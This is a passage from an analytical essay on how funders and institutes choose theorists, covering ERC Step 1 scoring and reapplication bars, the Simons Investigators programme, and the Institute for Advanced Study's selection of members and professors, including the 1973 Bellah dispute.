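The Scientific Council made another change for 2024 that affects how far a strong track record can make up for a weak plan. Reviewers at Step 1 used to give the project and the applicant separate marks from 1 to 5, and some panels added the two marks together for their first ranking.

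| Application | Applicant's mark | Project's mark | Old total | Number available for ranking since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding applicant, good project | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Good applicant, outstanding project | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The two applications tied under the old sum. Now reviewers are supposed to score the project before they consider any information about the applicant, and panels can use only that score to rank proposals before the discussion. Reviewers rate the applicant in words, from "outstanding" to "non-competitive", and the panel may not convert these ratings into numbers. Since the 2026 competitions, reviewers have also stopped writing comments on the applicant at Step 1. Leptin described those comments as often generic and occasionally gushing or unreasonably harsh.

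The old sum let some panels do openly what the NSF's visitors had criticised in some reviewers. The new rule makes this harder, although Leptin said that most panels already gave the project more weight. The project score still isn't blind, because a specialist in PE1 may recognise the author from the choice of problem or from the theorem on which the approach depends. The score also determines only the order in which proposals are discussed, and during the discussion panelists can talk about the applicant as much as the project.

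The Council considered going further and making review double-blind, so that reviewers and applicants wouldn't know each other's identity. It rejected this because it thought reviewers would find it almost impossible to judge whether an anonymous applicant could carry out the project. It also discussed hiding the applicant's identity only at Step 1, but most members wanted to see the track record before deciding whom to examine in depth. They wanted evidence that an applicant could do ambitious research. Leptin called the applicant's past research "the only way to assess this in the first instance" and described recognition by other researchers as indirect evidence.

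This argument is stronger in mathematics than in most fields. The plan is short, and its success depends on ideas the applicant hasn't had yet, so a reviewer has good reason to ask whether the applicant has had such ideas before. Applicants would also be hard to keep anonymous, because they often need to describe their own theorems to show that an approach is plausible.

But the argument doesn't rule out a blind first step. At Step 2 the panel would still see the track record and the specialists' reviews, and could question the applicant for half an hour. Some of the 44 places would go to people who turned out not to be capable of the work, which is a real drawback when a panel has 179 applicants. The ERC could find out how large this problem is by running a blind Step 1 alongside the usual one for a year and comparing the two shortlists.

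Instead the ERC has tried to make the track record more informative. Applicants list at most ten pieces of research, with an emphasis on recent work, and may explain briefly why each one matters. The ERC tells reviewers to ignore the prestige of the journals and of the applicant's institution. It no longer asks how many students an applicant has supervised, and it looks at applicants' other grants only at Step 2, to avoid paying for the same work twice. Leptin noted that people at famous institutions win more ERC grants, and that researchers dispute whether this is entirely because those applicants are better. Applicants can still list prizes, academy memberships and other signs of reputation. Most Council members wanted to keep these, but some disagreed.

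Long careers don't seem to give applicants much of an advantage. Under the old rules, people could apply for a Starting Grant between two and seven years after their doctorate. According to Leptin, applicants in the first year of that period did slightly worse than the rest, whose success rates were equal. This suggests that panels adjust for career stage, but it doesn't show how they treat two people of the same age with different reputations.

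The ERC tells panels to give past achievements more weight when they judge proposals for ERC Plus Grants, which fund its most ambitious projects. It plans to award about 30 of these grants a year, worth up to €7 million each, for research too bold or too large for an ordinary grant. It also tells panels to ask whether the applicant is "an undisputed leader in the field" compared with others at the same career stage. Someone with a very bold idea and a modest record therefore has to fit the idea into an ordinary grant, though few pure mathematicians would need €7 million.

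### Do the panels choose novel research?

In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) ran the best-known test of whether the ERC backs risky research. The ERC gave them data on its applicants, including those it rejected, and they compared the applicants' publications before and after the competition. Veugelers had served on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

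The study couldn't observe risk directly, so it used novelty as a substitute. It counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more credit for pairs that were harder to bring together. For example, the first paper to cite a soil science journal alongside a game theory journal would score highly. It makes some sense to treat novelty as a sign of risk, because novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited and also more likely to be ignored.

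Applicants with a history of novel research were less likely to win grants than applicants without one. The gap was larger for early-career applicants. It remained among applicants who had already published very highly cited papers, so panels weren't simply avoiding people whose unusual work had failed.

The researchers also tested whether winning a grant makes people more adventurous, by comparing the change in grantees' novelty with the change among unsuccessful applicants. They found no significant increase for holders of Advanced Grants. Early-career grantees did become more novel, but only relative to applicants rejected at the second step, and part of the gap arose because those applicants had cut back on novel work. In an invented example, if grantees go from 10% novel papers to 13% while rejected applicants fall from 10% to 8%, the gap is five percentage points, two of which come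 from rejected applicants being discouraged.

These results are a serious problem for a funder that advertised "high-risk, high-gain" research. Science|Business described the study as an analysis of early grants, which were awarded when the ERC still used the phrase. If panels penalised novelty even then, the phrase wasn't enough to stop them, and the ERC may have lost little by dropping it. Science|Business also reported the study's finding that overloaded panels took shortcuts. Panels have since become busier, but the ERC has also changed the scoring and the questions, so the penalty may not be the same size today.

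The measure has two limits in any field. It describes the applicants' earlier papers, so the study can't show whether the panels rejected novel proposals. A person may propose something more or less daring than their earlier work. The measure also detects only one kind of novelty, the combination of distant sources. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), the published version, has "novel" in its title where the working paper had "risky", which described what they measured less accurately.

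The measure is even weaker in pure mathematics. Mathematicians often cite few papers, and some of the best journals publish work from every branch of the subject, so a citation to one of them shows little about which fields an author has combined. Someone who proves an old conjecture by a completely new argument may cite the same journals as everyone else who has tried, and so get a low score. A statistician who applies a standard method to an unfamiliar science might get a high one. The measure would be better at detecting a proof that uses tools from a distant field, but only if the two fields publish in separate journals that nobody had cited together before.

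The study's main results pool many fields, so they are weak evidence that PE1 in particular penalises originality. A later study, *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, has the same limitation. In it, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz compared grantees with unfunded applicants they considered equally excellent, and found that the grants did not increase novelty. Asking specialists how original the funded theorems were would be more informative for mathematics, and is closer to what the ERC does when it has experts evaluate finished projects.

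### What a low grade costs

To limit the number of proposals, the ERC bars applicants who get low grades at Step 1 from applying in the next round or two. In April 2026 it tried to lengthen these bans.

| Result | Rule the ERC kept for 2027 | Stricter rule announced on 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C at Step 1 | Miss the next two annual rounds | Miss the next three |
| B at Step 1 | Miss the next round | Miss the next two |
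| "A not invited" at Step 1, or rejection at Step 2 | No wait | No wait |

In its letter announcing the change, the ERC (2026) explained that its panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but that some now had more than 250. It had already asked people to wait until their ideas were mature, with little effect. The longer bars would have applied to people who had submitted proposals in earlier years, when they could not have known about the new rules. Science|Business reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. On 29 April the ERC (2026) restored the usual rules for grants to individual researchers, but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which go to small groups.

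Even the usual rules could discourage bold proposals if panels are more likely to give them a B. Suppose a mathematician can write either a safe proposal, which has a 9% chance of a grant and otherwise gets an A without funding, or a bold one, which has a 12% chance of a grant but a 60% chance of a B at Step 1. The bold proposal is the better choice for a single year. Over two years, however, the safe choice gives a 17% chance of at least one grant and the bold one 15%, because the bold applicant will probably get a B and have to sit out the second year. The stricter rules would have made the bold choice worse over any longer period.

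These figures are invented, and the effect could be the opposite. Panels are supposed to reward ambition, so they may give a B to a competent but dull proposal and an A to a strange one. If so, the bars would discourage safe research. The outcome depends on which proposals get low grades, and the ERC's published statistics on recent rounds don't show this. The finding that rejected early-career applicants cut back on novel work gives some reason to worry, but it concerns rejection in general, and no one seems to have measured any further effect of the bars.

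The bars also encourage people to wait and prepare, which is what the ERC wants. For a mathematician, a more mature proposal usually means one with more partial results. Some of this preparation is useful, because an applicant who spends a year testing an idea may discover that it is hopeless. But the applicant has to do the work without the grant, which is easier for someone with a permanent post than for someone whose contract ends soon.

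Two other rules soften the penalty. Reviewers of a new application don't see the earlier grade or reviews, so a past rejection doesn't count against the applicant. And from 2027 people can apply for a Starting Grant at any time in the ten years after their doctorate, where previously they had five years, so missing one round matters less.

The ERC hasn't settled the rules for 2028. In its April letter, it warned that it might need similar restrictions in 2028 and 2029, and after the protests it promised only to consider other ideas. Mathematicians applying for a Consolidator Grant by the deadline of 12 January 2027 therefore don't know how long a B would bar them from reapplying.

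## How does the Simons Foundation choose its Investigators?

The mathematician and hedge-fund manager Jim Simons set up the Simons Foundation with his wife Marilyn. From 2012 to 2023, it picked theorists for what they had already done, gave them money for five years and let them choose what to work on. This was nearly the reverse of the ERC's approach, in which reviewers are supposed to score a project before they look at the person behind it.

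The Simons Foundation has discontinued the program, according to its *Simons Investigators* page. The foundation gives no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the awards had failed. It announced the last class on 28 August 2023. Those Investigators started in January 2024, so their first terms run until the end of 2028.

### Two pages and a CV

According to the University of Oxford's *Simons Foundation Investigators Program* guidance, a university could make nine nominations in the last call: two each in mathematics, physics, astrophysics and theoretical computer science, and one theoretical physicist who worked on the life sciences. The foundation expected to appoint at most four mathematicians, seven physicists, two astrophysicists and three computer scientists, and it filled all 16 places.

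A nomination consisted of a letter and a CV. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Simons Investigators in Mathematics, Physics, Astrophysics and Computer Science* page, the letter had to explain the nominee's distinctive contributions in no more than two pages, concentrating on the past five years and discussing a few important papers. The CV could be any length but had to name the nominee's doctoral advisor, the places and advisors of any postdoctoral work, and the students and postdocs the nominee had trained. Nominators didn't have to describe the nominee's future research, though they could mention it briefly within the two pages.

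So the foundation relied on track record and also collected a lot of information about reputation. Unlike the ERC, it asked whom a nominee had supervised, though mentoring was one of the things it wanted to support.

The foundation did not say in the call who would read the nominations, what criteria they would use, or whether they would consult outside specialists. A private foundation doesn't have to make any of this public, but outsiders can't check its decisions against confidential files the way the NSF's visitors could.

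The Simons Foundation's citations for its winners give some indirect evidence of how it chooses them. In *Simons Investigators*, the foundation's 2012 announcement of the first class, most of the 21 citations describe finished results. The citation for the number theorist Manjul Bhargava mentions an overarching goal, to count the basic objects of number theory, but then describes what he and his collaborators had already proved about elliptic curves. The foundation wrote these citations to congratulate people, so they may not give its real reasons, but they are at least consistent with a decision about past work.

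The foundation's stated aim was to support theorists "in their most productive years", when they were opening up new directions, leading their fields and training younger people. In practice it looked for midcareer researchers, typically people who had become full professors fairly recently. Its method assumes that someone who has had five very good years will have more of them. That is plausible, but people get nominated after unusually good periods, which are partly due to luck. Investigators could therefore do less impressive work after the award than before it, even if the money helped them.

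### Who reached the foundation

Researchers could not apply or nominate themselves, and the foundation asked nominators to keep the nomination secret from the nominee if possible. An unsuccessful nominee had therefore usually spent no time on the process and might never learn of the nomination, whereas most ERC applicants write a full proposal and get no grant. The nominator could also try again in a later year.

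The drawback is that researchers could not enter unless someone thought to nominate them, and nominees could not correct a letter that misdescribed their work. Universities also did much of the selection before the foundation saw any names. The University of New Mexico's memo *Simons Foundation Simons Investigators in Mathematics, Physics, Astrophysics and Computer Science* (2022) asked would-be nominators for a 200-word statement by 29 August, more than two months before the foundation's deadline. If nominators proposed more than two people in a field, or more than three in physics, the university would ask for longer letters and choose among the candidates. Colorado asked for the full letter and CV by an internal deadline in late September.

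These internal contests were harder at some universities than others, because a department with five outstanding geometers had the same two places in mathematics as a department with one. At USC, the research office was still advertising open slots for the last call, so a good candidate there needed only a willing nominator. The quota helped smaller departments, but it also meant the foundation could have missed the third-best mathematician at a very strong department, who might have been better than most of the people it did consider.

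The rules excluded many other theorists, including postdocs and company employees, regardless of the quality of their work. A nominee needed a tenured post in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Ireland, in a department that trained PhD students, with about the same teaching load as colleagues. Heads of department were ineligible if the job left them much less time for research. A tenure committee had already judged every eligible candidate worthy of a permanent job before a university's research office chose between them.

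The foundation's lists for the last three classes, from 2021 to 2023, contain 47 people at 21 universities.

| University | Awards each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford | 5 | 5 |
| Berkeley, Caltech, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Princeton | 3 | 15 |
| Columbia, Georgia Tech, New York University, Oxford, UC San Diego | 2 | 10 |
| Nine others | 1 | 9 |

Seven universities received 28 of the 47 awards, or 60%. Only four awards went outside the United States: two to Oxford and one each to Edinburgh and Toronto. The 12 mathematicians were a little more spread out, across nine universities with at most two at each.

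In 2023, MIT could make at most nine nominations and won five awards, so at least 56% of its nominees succeeded. The overall success rate can't have been that high unless the foundation received fewer than 30 nominations in total. In computer science, MIT was allowed two nominees, and both won, taking two of the field's three awards.

These figures don't prove that the foundation favoured famous universities. MIT hires many of the best theorists in the world, and a fair judge might have picked the same people. We can't separate ability from status bias without knowing whom the other universities nominated and how good their work was, and the foundation hasn't published the nominees' names or even how many there were.

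Personal connections may matter too. According to Georgia Tech's *Professor Named Simons Investigator*, Daniel Spielman of Yale nominated his former colleague Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist who won in 2023. Spielman, who had been in the first class of Investigators, was very well placed to judge Vempala's work and knew what kind of nominee won. A theorist of similar ability who had never worked with anyone like Spielman would probably have had a less persuasive letter.

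### What the award paid for

An Investigator in the last class receives up to $192,000 a year. Of this, $150,000 is for the Investigator's research and $10,000 is for the department's expenses, such as seminars and visitors. The university gets up to another 20% of the combined sum, or $32,000, for overheads. The maximum for the previous class was lower, at $132,000 a year with $100,000 for the Investigator, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Limited Submission* (2021) notice. By comparison, the NSF's grant to Williams was $70,000 a year for three years.

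Investigators can spend the research money on students, postdocs, travel, visitors, computers and up to one month of their own summer salary, and they don't have to tie it to a project. Vempala, for example, is best known for his work on algorithms, including ways to compute the volume of high-dimensional shapes, but he has also been developing a mathematical theory of how perception might emerge from neurons. He can spend the award on either, or on something else. Apart from ordinary grant rules, the only fixed duty in the call is to attend an annual meeting in October, which the foundation pays for.

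However, Investigators can't use the money to get out of teaching or to pay their salaries during a sabbatical. This is an odd restriction, since most theorists mainly need time. The foundation funds research leave separately through *Simons Fellows in Mathematics*, a program that is still running. It judges applicants on their accomplishments over the previous five years and on the potential impact of what they would do on leave. Investigators may not hold one of these fellowships during their award. The foundation also offers Targeted Grants for theoretical projects it describes as "high-risk", a phrase the ERC has removed from its guidance.

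The foundation evaluates an Investigator's scientific impact before the end of the fifth year, and can then renew the award once, for five more years. Nobody can be funded for longer than ten years. The foundation doesn't say on its program page or in the call what it counts as impact, who assesses it, or how many people have failed the evaluation.

This omission matters because the renewal affects how freely Investigators can work during the first five years. Suppose an Investigator spends four years learning a new field and produces one promising idea. Specialists who read the idea carefully might renew the award, but evaluators who counted papers or citations probably wouldn't. An Investigator who expected to be judged by those counts would have good reason to stay in the old field. The renewal criteria can therefore act as milestones even if the original award had none.

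### What mathematicians do after winning a prize

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether Simons Investigators did better research because of the award. The closest evidence from mathematics concerns the Fields Medal, which goes to two to four mathematicians every four years, none much over 40. Some Investigators have also won the medal. Bhargava won it two years after the foundation chose him, and June Huh, who applies geometry to combinatorics, won it one year after.

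In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared medalists with similarly brilliant contenders who hadn't won. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the medalists published less than before and turned to topics they hadn't worked on. Borjas and Doran concluded that this exploration reduced the number of papers the medalists wrote.

The economists compared medalists with contenders because the medalists' output might have fallen even without the award. Mathematicians might slow down in middle age, and anyone who has just had a spectacular few years is likely to have a less spectacular few years next. The contenders were also getting older and had published about as much, so the comparison helps separate these effects from the effect of winning. It still isn't an experiment, since a committee chose the winners and may have noticed something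 that isn't visible in publication rates. For example, it might have preferred people who had just finished the biggest project of their careers.

Borjas and Doran measured how much mathematicians published, and a mathematician who enters a new field has to spend time learning it. A drop in papers therefore doesn't show that the medal made mathematicians worse. David Mumford, for example, won the medal in 1974 for his work in algebraic geometry and later moved into computer vision. A funder that wants theorists to take risks should hope for some moves like that, and should expect fewer papers for a while when they happen. Counting papers can't settle whether the new work is worth the lost ones.

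The medal also differs from a Simons award in ways that could change the result. It comes with 15,000 Canadian dollars, whereas an Investigator in the last class gets up to $750,000 for research over five years. The Simons money can pay for students and postdocs, who write papers with their supervisors, so it may increase output even if the honour reduces it. Medalists also become famous and have to deal with invitations. They keep the medal even if they make no further progress, but the foundation can decline to renew an award. Some mathematicians work towards the medal for years and may feel free to relax or experiment once they have it, while Simons nominees weren't supposed to know they had been nominated. The study is better evidence about what happens when top mathematicians no longer have to prove themselves than about what happens when they get more money.

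### Howard Hughes investigators and project grants

The best-known evidence for funding people comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports biomedical scientists for renewable terms of several years and lets them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared its investigators with scientists on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. They regarded the institute as tolerant of early failure, and the NIH as having short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little patience with failure.

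The economists studied 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in 1993, 1994 or 1995. They compared how the investigators' output changed over time with that of 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and so might plausibly have been appointed themselves. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators.

After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics also shifted in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

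Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, and were not simply rising stars who would have succeeded anyway. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who writes 39% more papers will write more bad ones even without taking extra risk, and the number of flops grew by slightly less than the total. Higher output doesn't explain the increase in the very best papers as easily, since that increase was more than twice as large as the increase in papers overall.

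The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its researchers freedom and patience, but also a good deal of money and a famous name, and the study can't cleanly separate the effects of these. The institute may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something important, from letters or unpublished results that don't appear in a publication record. Weighting the comparison group by past achievements can't correct for that. If selection explains much of the difference, a funder who copied the freedom without the same judgement would see less benefit than the comparison suggests.

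The effect may also be smaller in mathematics because of how the earlier grants worked. Biologists who moved from the NIH to Howard Hughes no longer had to follow detailed plans, but mathematicians with NSF grants didn't have much of a plan to follow anyway. Williams, for example, could publish his formulas about knots although he hadn't planned them. Replacing his grant with a Simons award would have given him more money and spared him from writing the next proposal, but it might have changed his daily work very little. Howard Hughes also employs its investigators and pays their salaries, whereas Simons Investigators keep teaching. Citations are a slower and less reliable sign of success in pure mathematics than in biology, so a mathematics funder would learn less even from a study with the same design.

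The Simons Foundation could run a better test using its own records. It could ask specialists to compare the best papers that the winners and the nominees who came closest to winning wrote over the following ten years, with names removed where possible. Because a typical class has only about four mathematicians, such a study could detect only a fairly large effect. But it would compare people whom the same judges had considered nearly equal, which neither the Fields Medal study nor the Howard Hughes study could do.

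## How does the Institute for Advanced Study choose its members and professors?

Theorists who move to the Institute for Advanced Study stop teaching, usually for a year or two and occasionally for the rest of their careers, whereas Simons Investigators keep teaching during their awards. Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld, a brother and sister whose money came from a department store, founded the Institute in Princeton in 1930. It is independent of Princeton University, charges no tuition, and covers history and social science as well as mathematics and the natural sciences.

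Most researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study are members, who visit for a term to several years. The professors hold permanent posts and choose the members. In 2019–20 the Institute had 272 visiting scholars and 26 professors, according to its *Spotlight* (2019).

### Choosing members

The School of Mathematics takes about 85 members a year. *Applying for Membership in the School of Mathematics*, the Institute's guide for 2025–26 applicants, divides the places into five groups.

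| Type of membership | Places | Who can have one |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral | About 35 | People within five years of their doctorate, for one or two years |
| Joint postdoctoral | About 10 | Postdocs who hold a post shared with Rutgers or Princeton University |
| Von Neumann Fellowship | About 8 | Distinguished researchers 5 to 15 years after their doctorate |
| Other mid-career and senior | About 12 | Anyone more than five years past the doctorate, including professors on sabbatical |
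| Special year | About 20 | People at any stage who want to work on that year's theme |

The NSF pays for 16 to 24 of these places, so it supports some mathematicians through residencies as well as project grants. The theme for 2025–26 was an area where number theory, geometry and logic meet. Mathematicians in that area had about 20 extra places to apply for, while most probabilists had none.

Candidates apply by 1 December through MathJobs, a website that many mathematics departments use for hiring, and their referees must send letters by the same date. Ben Webster won a year at the Institute with his job-search research statement but did none of the research in it, which suggests that members are bound very little by their statements.

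The Institute for Advanced Study's *Applying to IAS* says the major consideration in all its Schools is whether the professors expect an applicant's stay to result in significant and original work. The professors have to predict what that person will do at the Institute, mostly within a year or two. The test doesn't mention benefits to society, and applicants don't have to tie their expected work to a list of objectives. The Institute considers both young people of outstanding promise and senior people with established reputations, so it openly allows reputation to count.

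Recommendation letters probably matter a great deal, although the Institute doesn't publish how its professors weigh them. In 2019–20 the School of Mathematics had six professors, too few to judge new work in every branch of the subject, so outside their own fields they have to rely on specialists. A recent PhD graduate may have only one or two papers, perhaps written with a supervisor, and a good letter can make clear which ideas were the student's. But the professors will naturally give more weight to a letter from a famous mathematician they know than to one from a stranger, even if both are accurate.

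The Institute selects about 200 members from more than 1,500 applicants in an average year, so at most about 13% succeed. Using its 2019 figure of about 250 members, the rate would be closer to 17%. Both figures include historians and social scientists, and the Institute gives no separate count of applicants in mathematics or physics.

Theoretical physicists apply to the School of Natural Sciences, whose professors select them by the same general test. In 2019–20 the School's nine professors worked on string theory, quantum gravity, astrophysics and biology, among other subjects. Many members of the Institute work on something close to a professor's interests, though others work in areas that no professor covers. Carl Kaysen, an economist who directed the Institute from 1966 to 1976, wrote in its *Report of the Director 1966-1976* (1976) that when the School hired physicists in new fields,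 the interests of its visitors broadened to match. In 1970–71 the physicist Freeman Dyson also invited a group of members to spend a year on axiomatic physics, which tries to derive physical theories from precise mathematical assumptions.

The professors get more feedback on their choices than a panelist who ranks 40 proposals and then leaves, because they have lunch with the people they pick, hear their seminars and see how the work turns out. The NSF and the ERC can't easily copy this advantage. But the professors also have a reason to pick people they would enjoy talking to. A mathematician whose subject interests none of them may get a fair reading but is unlikely to have an advocate.

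### Choosing professors

A poorly chosen member costs the Institute a year or two of salary, but a poorly chosen professor can stay for decades and help choose hundreds of members. The School of Mathematics now lists permanent faculty posts alongside memberships on the Institute's *Apply* page, which suggests that people can apply for professorships themselves. The clearest accounts of how the Institute made its decisions come from Kaysen's time.

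In 1967 the School of Natural Sciences had only two physics professors left, Dyson and Tullio Regge. Kaysen worked with them and consulted leading physicists elsewhere. They agreed on how many professors they needed, and in which fields, before looking for people. The Institute appointed Marshall Rosenbluth in plasma physics that year and John Bahcall in astrophysics in 1971. Stephen Adler and Roger Dashen, both young particle physicists, arrived as long-term members in 1966 and became professors in 1969. The Institute had therefore seen them work for three years before offering them permanent posts, which gave it better evidence than letters of recommendation would have.

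The trustees, who include business people and philanthropists as well as academics, made the formal appointments. It hardly mattered whether the director, the professors or the outside advisers made the final decision as long as they all agreed, but in 1973 they disagreed.

### The Bellah dispute

Kaysen wanted to build a School of Social Science. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz became its first professor in 1970, and no professor voted against him. Kaysen and Geertz then nominated Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion at Berkeley who had written about Japan and about the religious ideas in American public life, which he called civil religion. Bellah was already at the Institute as a visiting member for the year.

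The professors met on 15 January 1973 and voted against him, 13 to 8, with 3 abstentions. These figures come from a letter by six of the Institute's historians, Setton, Thompson and colleagues, in *The Mail*. *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series*, by the student journalist Schumer, gave the vote as 14 to 6 and described the post as a one-year appointment, but the historians were in a better position to know. The 13 opponents were five historians and all eight mathematicians who voted. All the physicists supported him.

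Outside scholars had also disagreed about Bellah's work. Bellah had written his doctoral thesis about Japan, and according to Schumer, Edwin Reischauer, a Harvard historian of Japan, doubted that anyone surpassed Bellah in combined breadth and depth. Stanley Cavell, a Harvard philosopher, thought the work did not show enough "general intellectual distinction". Both Bellah's supporters and his opponents could therefore cite an outside scholar who agreed with them.

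According to Howard (1975), in *Kaysen Named Lecturer Again After 1973 Godkin Cancellation*, Kaysen argued that the professors had no jurisdiction because Bellah would belong to a new department. He took the nomination to the trustees, who approved it. He had a point, though the argument was also convenient for a director who had just lost a vote. If the existing professors could veto every appointment in a subject they didn't practise, they could keep the subject out of the Institute or admit only the parts that resembled their own subjects.

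The opponents replied that they had nothing against social science. At the meeting where they rejected Bellah, the professors also voted 15 to 2, with 6 abstentions, to support a strong social science program. Setton and colleagues added that 8 of the 17 professors who had publicly declared a lack of confidence in Kaysen were historians, so the revolt wasn't a plot by mathematicians to run the Institute. That seems right, although supporting social science in general doesn't show that someone can judge a sociologist.

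The quarrel then reached the newspapers, along with confidential evaluations of Bellah's work. *Time*'s Education page reported talk of "second-rate scholarship" and "breach of confidence" in the Institute's halls. *The "Bellah Affair" at Princeton* (Bortolini, 2011), a sociologist's history of the episode, describes how the two camps defended different ideas of academic freedom and how sociologists elsewhere took the affair as an attack on their discipline by scientists and historians. Professors could see the right to choose their colleagues as part of academic freedom, while a sociologist could see a veto by mathematicians as a threat to it.

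Neither side won the argument. Bellah withdrew after his eldest daughter died in April 1973. The trustees kept the School of Social Science, which appointed the economist Albert Hirschman in 1974. Kaysen announced his resignation the following year.

Bellah later wrote *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a widely read study of American individualism, and received the National Humanities Medal in 2000. His later success makes "second-rate" look harsh, but it doesn't prove the vote was a mistake. The professors had to judge the work that existed in 1973, and a book can be influential without having the qualities that Cavell found missing.

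Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, even when they disagree about whether it is interesting. Sociologists have no comparable way to settle an argument about civil religion. A mathematician who demands the same certainty from a sociologist will reject nearly everyone, but one who defers to sociologists can't tell a good field from a field whose members praise each other. Letters help only when they agree. When Reischauer and Cavell disagree, the reader has to know something about the subject to decide whose judgement to trust. The physicists had similar training to the mathematicians and had read the same kind of evidence, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

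Choosing a professor is harder in a new subject, because the Institute has few insiders to ask. Geertz was its only professor of social science, and he had helped to nominate Bellah. A sensible remedy would have been to agree on outside judges before anyone named a candidate, so that neither side could choose its experts afterwards.

Some of the professors did propose rules for appointments. The number theorist Selberg (1973) drafted one set in *Procedure for Consideration of Nominations for Faculty Appointments*, and Adler and the mathematician John Milnor made their own proposals. The trustees' governance committee then prepared the Institute for Advanced Study's *Sketch for IAS Appointment Procedure for Established Schools* (1974), in which an "established" School meant one with at least three professors. Social science reached that number only when Hirschman arrived, so the committee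 evidently saw that a very small School needed separate treatment.

### Flexner's case for freedom

Abraham Flexner, the Institute's first director, told one potential recruit that there would be "no duties—only opportunities". According to Public Discourse (2017), he planned a place without committees, faculty meetings or students to supervise. The professors were nevertheless holding meetings by 1973.

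Flexner gave his reasons in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), an essay for *Harper's Magazine*. He recalls a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who wanted to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Eastman thought the most useful scientist in the world was Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner answered that Marconi had done almost nothing that mattered. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves, and neither cared whether the work had a use. After that, Flexner argued, somebody was bound to build a radio. His other examples include group theory, the study of symmetry to which Williams's reflection groups belong. Mathematicians developed it with no application in mind, and physicists later needed it to explain the light that atoms give off.

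Flexner argued that nobody can tell in advance which seemingly useless ideas will turn out to matter, so a funder who demands usefulness will reject some of the best ones. The few that matter are valuable enough to justify funding the rest. *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes him conceding that freedom would release "some harmless cranks" and waste "some precious dollars". He also thought that freeing the human mind was worth doing even if nothing useful came of it.

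The first step of Flexner's argument is strong, and it supports the decision of every funder in the earlier sections not to demand a product. The second depends on numbers he didn't have. He chose examples that had succeeded, and for each of them there might be a thousand forgotten theorems. Even if the numbers support him, they justify freedom from required results, not freedom from all duties. Hertz held an ordinary professorship when he detected radio waves. Maxwell developed his theory partly as a professor in London and partly on his estate in Scotland, when he held no post.

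### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, a graduate student at Princeton University around 1940, thought that having no duties could harm the Institute's researchers. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he pities the brilliant people there who had nothing to do except think. When they ran out of ideas, as everyone eventually does, they felt guilty because they had no excuse, and the guilt made it harder to think. They had no experimenters nearby to bring them puzzles and no students to ask awkward questions. A university teacher in the same slump can still feel useful by giving a decent lecture, and sometimes finds a new problem while explaining an old one. Feynman said he would never take a job without teaching.

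Teaching may have kept Feynman going, as he believed, but his new ideas came when he let himself do something useless, which is close to what Flexner recommended. While teaching at Cornell after the war, Feynman decided he was burned out. He recovered when he stopped worrying about importance and worked out, for fun, the motion of a wobbling plate that someone had thrown in the cafeteria. He traced his Nobel Prize work back to that problem.

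The objection also applies more to professors than to members. Someone who comes for a year leaves students and committees only temporarily, and may not have time to run out of ideas. Kaysen believed that members went home with new perspectives and that contact with the professors was especially valuable to the younger ones. The young members can ask the awkward questions that Feynman wanted from students. As for contact with experimenters, Kaysen reported in 1976 that the physics professors had become more closely involved with experimental work than their predecessors, although their own work remained theoretical. That part of the objection doesn't apply to most pure mathematicians, whose fields have no experimenters.

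Some evidence from the Institute itself supports Feynman. In 1965 the trustees set up a committee to examine how well the Institute was working. It learned that some members felt isolated because they were young or shy or spoke little English, and that in some cases this reduced what they got out of the year. The Institute had been so eager to protect their independence that it had neglected their other needs. Kaysen also complained that the cafeteria was so crowded that people had to give up their seats, which prevented the long lunches where they could try out ideas too rough for a seminar. An institute can fix this lack of company without requiring anyone to teach.

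Neither Flexner nor Feynman offered any data. A better test of Feynman's claim would compare professors' work before and after they moved to the Institute, and compare them with equally good theorists who stayed at universities. It would also have to distinguish a slump from a change of subject, since the Fields medalists whom Borjas and Doran studied published less partly because they were trying new topics.

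### What do members produce?

The Institute usually cites prizes as evidence of its success. The Institute for Advanced Study (2020) counted 34 Nobel laureates, 42 of the 60 Fields medalists and 19 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, another of the highest honours in mathematics, among its current and former affiliates. These figures show that the professors attract exceptional people, but not how the stay affected them.

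Some of the prizewinners did the work first. Einstein and Niels Bohr had their Nobel Prizes before the Institute opened, and T. S. Eliot had published *The Waste Land* 26 years before he visited in 1948. It would be possible to leave such people out and count only prizes for work that members did during or after a stay, but that would solve only part of the problem. Members may do better than other researchers for two reasons:

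members' lead = effect of the stay + lead they would have had anyway.

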